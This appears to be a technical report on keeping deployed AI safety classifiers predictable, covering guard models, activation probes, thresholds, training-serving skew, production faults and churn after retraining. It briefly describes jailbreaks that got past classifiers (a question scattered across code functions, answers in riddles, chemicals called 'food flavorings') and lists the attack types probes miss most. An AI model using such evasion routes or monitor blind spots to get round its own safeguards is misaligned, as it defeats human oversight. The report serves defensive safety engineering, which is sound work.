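# Separating training from serving to keep deployed safety classifiers predictable

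## Safety classifiers in production and how their behaviour is measured

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that an AI service runs beside its main model to decide whether a prompt, a response or an action may go through. This report uses the more general term "safety monitor" for any deployed model whose output allows, blocks or flags something. Companies run safety monitors because training the main model to refuse harmful requests has not been enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) justifies building one on the grounds that current training methods do not make refusals robust against people who deliberately try to get around them.

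A busy safety classifier makes millions of decisions a day, and people come to rely on them. A programmer expects a debugging request that was allowed on Monday to be allowed on Tuesday, and the company running the classifier expects a request that was blocked in testing to stay blocked. Operators of large internet services have spent decades learning to keep software predictable while changing it, but mostly software whose failures are easier to notice than a misclassified request.

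### The path of a request

Suppose a student asks a chat service to "Explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited the Apache Struts vulnerability". Kramár and colleagues give this prompt as an example of a harmless question that looks like an attack. An input check, which is a monitor, reads the prompt before the main model answers. If the prompt passes, the main model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An output check reads the answer as it is written and can stop it before it is finished. Each check produces a verdict, and ordinary code turns the verdict into an action, such as releasing the answer, refusing, or sending the request to a different model.

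*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described this layout at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Attackers then found ways past both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one attack that scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a harmless-looking program and told the model to reassemble it. Another had the model answer in riddles, or call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the response looked harmless to a classifier that had never seen the prompt. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the response together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. Hired testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older pair over 695,000 attempts and 2 in the new classifier over 226,000, so the new classifier's rate was about half that of the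 pair.

What the service does with a flagged request matters as much to the user as the classifier's decision. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set up the service to send flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and to tell the user so. Our student would still get an answer about Equifax, but from the weaker model, which is a milder penalty for a wrong flag than a refusal.

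### Guard models and activation probes

A guard model is a safety monitor that reads text and is separate from the model it protects. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese company Sangfor runs in production. It has 1.7 billion parameters, small for a language model, and labels each conversation "black" or "white", with a category of harm and a written justification. Ming, Chen and colleagues observe that most guard models are not updated after release. A separate model is convenient to manage because replacing the main model does not change the guard's output for a given text. It also adds to computing costs, by 23.7% for Anthropic's first classifiers, according to the company.

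An activation probe is far cheaper. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These are the model's activations, or hidden states, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as its input. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes

s = σ( b + (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ )

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, n is the number of tokens, w is a list of weights and b a constant, both learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result s is the probe's score for the prompt. The main model has computed the activations anyway, so the only added work is the sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google: about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer, against about 8 billion for a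 separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

The saving comes with a dependence on the probe's backbone, the model whose states the probe reads. The weights w were fitted to that backbone's activations, so if the company swaps the backbone, the probe still runs but applies the same weights to different activations.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its public Gemini service. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed that deployment, tested their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they hid an attack request inside a very long prompt full of code, a linear probe that averaged over tokens missed it 99% of the time, because a few telling tokens barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands. The probe they selected for further experiments, which takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, missed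 3% of these requests.

Guard models and probes also work together. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a first threshold, the service calls a guard model that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the guard's. Anthropic tested the system in a shadow run, on live traffic but without acting on the verdicts, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. To reproduce an earlier verdict from such a system, an engineer needs both monitors, the rule for combining them, the cut-offs at each stage and the exact version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 being monitored.

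### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A monitor flags any input that scores at or above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study the common method of scoring a stored set of harmless prompts and setting the threshold so that 1% of them score at or above it. That 1% is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. The two rates at the deployed threshold make up the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold cannot increase either rate and in practice lowers both, so a service that wants fewer wrong flags will usually miss more attacks unless it also improves the model.

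A false-positive rate that would look excellent in a laboratory can be unusable in a product. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones a day (the numbers are invented). If its monitor has a 1% false-positive rate and catches 900 of the harmful prompts, it produces 100,000 wrong flags a day, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the same traffic gives 5,000 wrong flags, and about 15% of all flags are correct. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues weighted errors unequally when they chose their threshold. In their sum of errors, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks has a weight of 5, and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions has a weight of 2.

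The same monitor has a different error rate on each kind of input. Kramár and colleagues compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a guard model:

| Input | Error counted | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | wrong flag | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | wrong flag | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attack prompts | miss | 8.58% | 8.58% |
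| Attacks inside very long prompts | miss | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | miss | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | miss | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The student's Equifax question belongs in the second row, where the probe's error rate is about ten times its rate on ordinary coding prompts. So the statement that a monitor "has a 1% false-positive rate" is incomplete without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it.

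Classifiers that refuse the same share of a test set can refuse different shares of live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set the thresholds of their older pair of classifiers and its replacement so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the older pair refused 0.073% and the replacement 0.038%, a difference of almost a factor of two. These production figures are shares of all traffic, including harmful requests, because nobody has labelled every live request. They approximate the false-positive rate only if nearly all the refused requests are harmless, and otherwise overstate it.

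Researchers often prefer a measure that avoids choosing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC is a fair way to compare two designs before anyone has picked a threshold, but it reveals little about how a deployed monitor behaves. For example, a monitor with a threshold of 5 might score three harmless prompts at 1, 2 and 3 and two harmful ones at 6 and 8. It makes no mistakes, and its AUROC is 1. If a change in the system then adds 3 to every score, the harmless prompts score 4, 5 and 6 and the harmful ones 9 and 11. The AUROC is still 1, but the monitor now flags two of the three harmless prompts. As Shire and Kim point out, AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a check built on it can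 miss this kind of change. A service that needs consistent verdicts should therefore monitor the operating point.

How readily a classifier should block requests is a policy decision, and companies revise it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The same announcement introduced a newly trained classifier, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change in the other direction in August, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to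 the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Both changes had good reasons, but a user who sent the same prompt in June, July and August could have been treated differently each time, because retraining changes which requests a classifier flags.

### Reliability engineering and its targets

Site reliability engineering is the practice of running large software services by measuring how well they work, setting numerical targets for them, and using the measurements to decide how fast the software may change. It began at Google over two decades ago, and Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write in *AI in SRE* that its core ideas remain the industry standard. It does not aim for perfect reliability because, as *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on the subject, argues, more reliability past a certain point makes a service worse by slowing every improvement and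 costing a great deal. Someone using a phone that works 99% of the time cannot tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time.

The targets are called service-level objectives. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines one as a target value, or range of values, for something the operator measures, such as 99% of a certain kind of request finishing in under 100 milliseconds. The chapter advises against using averages for response times, and gives an example in which a typical request takes 50 milliseconds but one in twenty takes twenty times as long.

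The error budget is the amount of failure permitted by a target below 100%. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them. At Google, developers may release new versions while some of the budget is left. If failures use it up, releases stop and the engineers work on stability. If the target for a quarter is 99.999%, the budget is 0.001% of requests, and an incident that fails 0.0002% of them uses a fifth of it. The budget settles a long-standing disagreement between developers, who want to release, and reliability engineers, who would prefer to avoid releases, because both sides use the same number.

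Some of this surely applies to safety monitors, which are services that receive requests and can crash or answer too late. But the usual error budget counts only failures that a server can detect, and a wrong verdict is not one of them because it comes back on time and in the right format. With 10 million prompts a day and a 99.99% target, the budget allows 1,000 failed requests a day. A monitor that answered every request promptly but wrongly flagged 100,000 would have used none of this budget. According to Google's handbook, every system should track whether its answers are correct, but meeting that standard is "usually not an SRE responsibility". Site reliability engineers have begun to look harder at failures of this general kind. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails.

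Some monitor failures are also more serious than others. In Google's example of an address book, engineers fix the problem soon if profile pictures fail to load, but it can be right to take the whole service down if one user's private contacts appear on another user's screen. A missed attack may be closer to the leaked contacts, and someone may also be deliberately looking for one. Requests that fail because of a faulty disk fail more or less at random, whereas an attacker who finds one prompt that gets past the monitor can send it again and tell others. A miss rate of one in ten thousand on past attacks therefore doesn't guarantee the same rate on future ones.

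Besides setting targets and budgets, reliability engineers keep the systems that build software separate from the systems that run it, give each release a version number, try it on a small share of traffic first, and keep the previous version ready in case they need to go back. These practices developed for software for which "working" had a fairly clear meaning. It is still unclear which of them apply to a model whose verdicts matter for safety, and what "the same behaviour" would have to mean before anyone could promise it.

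## What separating training from serving fixes, and what it leaves free to change

Companies that run machine learning on a large scale usually divide the work between a training pipeline, which collects data, fits a model and produces a candidate for release, and a serving pipeline, which runs a released model on live requests. Data still flows between the two, so "separate" needs a more exact definition before anyone can promise anything about a classifier's verdicts based on it.

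### What the split requires

Under a strict split, training ends by writing an artefact, a file or set of files that nobody edits afterwards. Even a small correction means producing a new artefact with a new name. The artefact must then pass a gate before it goes into service. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist by Breck, Cai and colleagues based on Google's production systems, calls for an automated system that must either "bless" a new model or veto it. The servers then load the artefact with read-only access. They can write logs, and engineers can train on those logs, but the results reach users only in a later artefact, which must also pass the gate.

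When training is separate from serving, nobody can alter a safety monitor by sending it requests. The server runs the same weights that engineers tested, and it can confirm this when it loads the file by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents. When a user complains about a verdict, engineers can look up which artefact produced it.

However, a gate catches only the problems its tests can detect. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice, recommends checking a model just before export, and reports that many teams with continuous releases check its AUROC at that point. Because AUROC ignores the threshold, this check would pass a candidate whose scores had all shifted upwards. Breck and colleagues also suggest comparing a candidate's predictions with those of the previous version, within tight limits, which would expose such a shift.

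Well before anyone used language models as guards, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described a problem they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A model mixes its inputs together, so a change to one can alter the effect of all the others. If an input, such as a table that sorts words into topics, came from a source that might change without warning, they advised using a frozen, versioned copy until someone had vetted the update. They also warned that a threshold set by hand may be wrong once the model has trained on new data. An operator should therefore freeze a threshold together with the weights it was chosen for, and choose it again when the weights change.

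When training is split from serving, only the permission to change the model has to be separate. The early papers recommend sharing code and having researchers and engineers work closely together. Zinkevich tells engineers to use the same code in training and serving wherever they can, and Sculley and colleagues trace some of the mess in real systems to "overly separated" research and engineering roles.

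### Systems that learn from their users

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, is the usual warning against letting a system learn while it serves. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Within a day, a coordinated group of users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft suspended it and apologized.

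Tay is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (The Hacker News, 2016) noted that people reportedly got some of the offensive messages by asking Tay to repeat what they had typed, and that Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. A chatbot whose weights never change can also repeat a slur. Only the messages that Tay composed itself could have come from learning on Twitter, and outsiders could not tell whether they did without knowing the flaw.

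A more recent product comes close to learning in service. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, retrains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Servers run the current version while Cursor's software records how people respond, for example whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied follow-up. The training pipeline turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. If the new version does well, it replaces the old one. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, Cursor found that this training raised the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%.

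Cursor's servers do not write to the weights, so Cursor meets the strict definition of separating training from serving. Yet Composer can change four times in a day. The separation lets engineers trace each change to a release, but it doesn't limit how often they release.

Tests before release did not prevent every problem, either. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor's staff noticed the falling edit rate in their monitoring and changed the reward. A safety monitor retrained on user complaints could drift in a similar way, since users complain about wrong flags but attackers do not report successful attacks.

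### Training-serving skew

Separating training from serving creates a new problem, because two systems now have to process the same text in the same way. Engineers call a mismatch between them training-serving skew, and it is easy to cause by accident. Almeida, writing for the bank Nubank, points out that training and serving happen in different environments and that different people usually maintain them.

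A toy monitor adds up points and flags any prompt that totals 2 or more. The word "exploit" is worth 1.7 points and the word "server" 0.2. A prompt gets another 0.2 if it names a product on a list of software with known security holes. The training code converts each prompt to lower case before looking up its words. Someone sends the prompt "Exploit the Struts server", and Struts is on the list.

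| What is different in serving | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.1 | flagged |
| The input code keeps capital letters, so it recognizes neither "Exploit" nor "Struts" | 0 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | allowed |
| Someone has taken Struts off the list | 1.7 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.9 | allowed |
| The library rounds each weight to the nearest half | 1.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.5 | allowed |

The weights file is identical in all four rows.

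The capital letters are an example of input code that differs between training and serving. Breck and colleagues explain that researchers want flexible training code for experiments, while serving code has to be fast, so a company ends up with two programs for the same calculation. In a guard model, the input code includes the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the markers that show who is speaking. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Cursor says it trains its model with exactly the tool format it uses in production to avoid this kind of mismatch.

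The shortened list is an example of changed data. Zinkevich warns that if a model consults a table both in training and in service, someone may update the table in between. He advises engineers to log each input as the server computed it and to train on the log. YouTube's home page improved significantly when its engineers did this. A frozen copy of the list would also have preserved the verdict in the example. But a frozen copy can't prevent other changes in the data, such as users starting to discuss a product that did not exist when the company trained the monitor.

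The rounding is an example of a difference in libraries or numerics. Real libraries round far more finely than this, so they change a verdict only when the score is already close to the threshold. Such a change can go unnoticed because the monitor keeps returning verdicts. Other mismatches between libraries are much easier to notice. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on the experience of Google's reliability engineers, describes an outage in which new models could not work with older production programs that lacked the software features they needed. The mismatch also slowed the return to the previous version.

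Zinkevich also lists feedback loops as a cause of skew. When training and serving are strictly separated, these loops can affect the classifier only through the data that engineers collect for the next version.

The first and last mistakes in the table have a simple test. Zinkevich's rule is that the same example should give "exactly the same result" in training and in serving, and that any discrepancy probably means an engineering error. O'Reilly's guide recommends a "golden set" of hand-picked inputs with expected answers, which engineers can run against every new model. But when Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google, they concluded that the check for skew was perhaps the most important on their list and the least implemented. Skew had caused production problems for many of those teams.

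### Frozen weights and frozen behaviour

"Frozen" can describe the weights alone, the whole release bundle (the weights and everything else that determines a monitor's verdicts), or the monitor's behaviour, where the same request always gets the same verdict. The "frozen guardrail probes" in the title of Shire and Kim's study, for example, have fixed weights, but the backbone they read from changes. A checksum can verify that weights are frozen, but the only way to check behaviour is to send requests to the running service and examine the answers.

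People often slide from frozen weights to frozen behaviour without noticing. To make the inference valid, they would need four premises:

1. Nobody changes the weights after release.
2. Every request reaches a server that runs those weights in the intended set-up.
3. The server performs the same calculation every time.
4. Whenever a user sends the same request, the model receives the same input.

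If all of these premises hold and the threshold is fixed, the same request gets the same verdict. Separating training from serving ensures that the premise about the weights holds, but it does little to ensure the others, all of which have failed at Anthropic since the summer of 2025.

### Three faults in the summer of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to infrastructure bugs alone. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims to give users the same quality on all of them.

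On August 5, the routing system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, and some users could have repeated problems while others noticed none.

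On August 25 Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its TPU servers. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

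The hardest fault to find was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. It dated back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration. Part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and part used 32-bit numbers. In a hypothetical example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.4120 and 0.4115 both become roughly 0.4121 in the 16-bit format that Anthropic used, but remain distinct in 32 bits. Different steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a worse bug. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens by an approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes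 (the number of requests a chip processes together). The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and switching on the debugging tools could also change the outcome.

Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company undid the change for all three, although it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

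The post-mortem is about the text Claude wrote, and it reports no wrong verdicts from safety classifiers. Its lessons apply only partly to classifiers. An activation probe that scores a prompt does not pick tokens, so a fault in token selection would not change its score. But a guard model that writes its label as text, as Sangfor's does with "black" and "white", picks tokens like any other language model. If the software drops the most probable token, a guard that gives "black" a probability of 0.97 will write something else. Misrouting can affect any monitor that runs on more than one server configuration.

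### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and releases changes to a small "canary" group before everyone else. None of this revealed the extent of the problem. Benchmark results were noisy, and they held up because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing. According to Anthropic's page of updates, *Model output quality* (2025), the routing fault had been live for about a month when the company opened a public incident.

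Afterwards Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on its production servers. It also added a test for unexpected characters before deployment and promised better debugging tools. Some engineers thought this was the wrong emphasis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic checks of one piece of code against a known answer. He has a point, because the approximate method of finding the top tokens could have been checked against the exact one. But a unit test would have caught this bug only if it had covered the batch sizes that triggered it.

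Safety monitors should be easier to test than chatbots, because a monitor returns a score or a label, and engineers can store the expected one in advance. They still need to send a large enough golden set of stored prompts through the same routing as users' requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers at random, a test with 100 prompts has about a 45% chance of missing the fault because every prompt reaches a correct server. With 1,000 prompts, the chance falls to about 1 in 3,000. This calculation doesn't hold under sticky routing if the test sends all its prompts in a single session, because they would probably all go to the same place. A misrouted prompt also reveals the fault only if its score changes.

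### Three product changes in the spring of 2026

In March and April 2026 users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. On high, Claude had sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have stopped. Users preferred better answers to faster ones, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

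On March 26 Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The company fixed it on April 10.

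The last change, on April 16, added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses, and to 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. They removed the line on April 20.

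Willison (2026) wrote that the models themselves "were not to blame", and Anthropic could confirm at once that its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude, was unaffected. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that some told the company they felt "gaslit". Both sides had reason to believe what they did. Anthropic's API was working normally, but a programmer who typed the same request as in February got a worse answer because the model was no longer receiving the same input and settings.

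Similar changes could affect a safety monitor. If the software dropped the earlier turns of a conversation, the monitor would receive only the end of an attack spread over several messages. If a guard model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, a request for shorter reasoning could change some of the labels, though the person who made the request might well consider it a formatting change. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a longer trial and a gradual release. An operator could reasonably treat a guard model's prompt the same way.

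### What has to be fixed besides the weights

An operator who wants a monitor to give the same request the same verdict has to keep all of these fixed between releases:

- the tokenizer and the rest of the input code, including how much of a conversation the monitor reads and what the code drops when the conversation is too long
- the monitor's own prompt, if it is a language model, and settings such as reasoning effort and the method of picking tokens
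- every list or table the monitor consults, and every other model whose output it uses, which for an activation probe means the exact backbone
- the threshold, any rule for combining the scores of several monitors, and the code that turns a verdict into an action
- the numerical precision, the libraries, the compiler and the type of chip, although the other requests in the same batch may still shift a score slightly
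- the routing, so that each request reaches a server with the intended version and configuration

Engineers can store nearly everything on this list with the weights, under one version number. Routing is an exception, because where a request goes depends on the state of the service at that moment. Each server can instead attach its version and configuration to every verdict it returns, so that an automatic check can compare them with the version and configuration intended for that request.

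## What identical behaviour can mean when a classifier is retrained

Keeping all of this fixed protects a monitor's verdicts from changing between releases. But companies retrain monitors, deliberately changing the weights, because attackers keep finding new prompts. A customer who asks for "the same behaviour" from the new version could mean scores that are identical to the last bit, or only the same rough ordering of prompts from harmless to harmful, or something in between.

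### Five standards of sameness

A toy monitor flags any prompt scoring 5 or more. Engineers test it on three harmless prompts and three attacks. The old version gets two wrong, flagging a harmless question about the Equifax breach and missing an attack written as a riddle. The other prompts include a recipe, a debugging request and a ransomware request, which the engineers have put in a protected set of inputs whose verdicts must not change.

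| Version | Recipe (harmless) | Debugging (harmless) | Equifax (harmless) | Riddle (attack) | Phishing (attack) | Ransomware (attack) | Strictest standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 9 | |
| A | 1.2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 9 | same verdict on every input |
| B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | same verdict on the protected set |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | same error rates |
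| D | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 12 | same ranking |

The strictest standard, same bits, requires every score to match exactly. It permits little more than a faster server or a new file name. Version A fails it because one score rose from 1 to 1.2, though no user would notice.

Version A gives the same verdict on every input in the table. That standard allows scores to change as long as they stay on the same side of the threshold. Nobody can verify it for a real monitor, because people can type an unlimited number of prompts, so testing can find a changed verdict but can't rule one out.

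Version B now catches the riddle, which is an improvement but still fails the second standard. It passes on the protected set, but it would also have passed if it had started missing the phishing request, because that prompt isn't in the set.

Version C wrongly flags the recipe and no longer flags the Equifax question. It still flags one harmless prompt in three and catches two attacks in three, so its error rates are the same as before. A standard that only requires equal error rates allows any number of these swaps, even though users whose harmless prompts are newly flagged are worse off.

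Version D adds 3 to every score. The prompts stay in the same order, but the monitor now flags five of the six.

A retrained classifier that matches the old one bit for bit also meets all the other standards. One that only gives the same verdict on every input keeps the same results on the protected set and the same error rates, but it may rank inputs differently, since two scores on the same side of the threshold can swap places. A version can also pass on the protected set and have much worse error rates elsewhere, so an operator who needs both standards met has to test for each.

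Real systems fail in the same way as version D. In one of the backbone updates that Shire and Kim studied, a frozen probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC, which measures only ranking, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons. Classifiers with nearly equal AUROCs can also perform very differently at a strict threshold. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) reports two detectors with AUROCs of 0.9943 and 0.9946. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first catches 46.59% of the malware and the second 59.15%.

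A new prompt can have a similar effect without any retraining. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested language models that judge safety according to a written policy. When the policy was reworded, the ranking of the items stayed similar, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94, but 2.9% to 7.4% of the items switched between pass and fail.

### Churn and its limits

Churn is the share of inputs on which two versions give different verdicts. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, defined it in 2016, while working on models that Google retrained repeatedly. For n inputs,

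churn = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ old(xᵢ) ≠ new(xᵢ) ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they agree.

Their example compares an old classifier that is right 90% of the time with a new one that is right 91% of the time. On 1,000 prompts, the old version makes 100 mistakes and the new one makes 90. In the best case, the old version also made all 90 of those mistakes, so the two disagree on only 10 prompts and churn is 1%. In the worst case, the accuracies are the same but the two have no mistakes in common, so they disagree on all 190 prompts that either gets wrong and churn is 19%.

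Churn can't go above 19% here because two versions that are both right must agree. Every disagreement therefore involves a mistake by at least one of them, and there are only 100 + 90 mistakes to go around. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove the general rule that churn is at most the sum of the two error rates. When there are only two possible verdicts, the exact figure is

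churn = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates and b is the share of inputs that both versions get wrong. In the example, b can be anything from 0 to 9%, which gives the range from 19% down to 1%. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the problem with two fine-tuned language models that are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of predictions. With two possible answers, that is as far apart as they could be.

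The rate at which two versions of a safety monitor disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so the limit is lowest where the monitor already works well. If two versions each flag 0.05% of harmless prompts, they can disagree on at most 0.1% of them. But Google's Gemini probe missed 42.46% of attacks disguised as stories, and a retrained version with the same miss rate could disagree with it on up to 84.92% of those attacks.

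Engineers can measure churn without labels by running both versions on the same traffic and counting the differences. They need labels only to find out which version was right. According to Cormier and colleagues, labelling 10 disagreements in the 1% case is enough to show that the new classifier is better, because it is right in all of them. In the 19% case, it is right in only 10 of every 19, so engineers would have to label almost 1,000. Unnecessary churn annoys users and also makes a real improvement harder to prove.

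### Why the same data gives different verdicts

Neural network training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured how much this randomness matters by training an image classifier several times on the same data. Each run reached about 92% accuracy, but two runs disagreed on 8% of the test images.

| What the runs had in common, besides the data | Churn |
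|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0% |
| Order of examples | 7.9% |
| Starting weights | 5.7% |
| Both, on ordinary processors | 0% |
| Both, on GPUs | 3.7% |

The last row is above zero because GPU arithmetic can vary slightly from run to run, which also affects deployed monitors. A retrained model can meet the same-bits standard only if engineers repeat the old training run exactly on suitable hardware. They might do that to confirm where a file of weights came from, but it can't improve a monitor because it reproduces the old one.

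Churn was higher on larger tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the runs were about 76% accurate and disagreed on 15% of the images. Some of those disagreements were between two wrong answers, which can't happen with a monitor that can only allow or flag.

Random choices matter this much because many different models fit the training data about equally well. These models agree where there are many training examples but can disagree where there are few. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) found that the inputs on which these models disagree often included most of the inputs whose predictions changed when a model was updated on new data. An operator could therefore train a few extra versions before launch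 and compare them to learn which prompts' verdicts are likely to change later.

The most recent measurements come from chemistry. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) retrained classifiers on random resamples of the same training set, each containing about 63% of the original examples. Across nine data sets, two retrainings differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules. These training sets had at most 4,658 examples, and a safety monitor trained on far more data would probably be steadier. In the one task where the researchers varied the amount of data, disagreement tended to fall with more data but levelled off well above zero.

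On the three most unbalanced data sets, the rarer class was two to four times less stable than the common one. In one, 25.1% of the rarer class changed label between retrainings, compared with 8.2% of the common class. If attacks are the rarer class in a monitor's training data, its labels for attacks may be its least stable.

### Regressions

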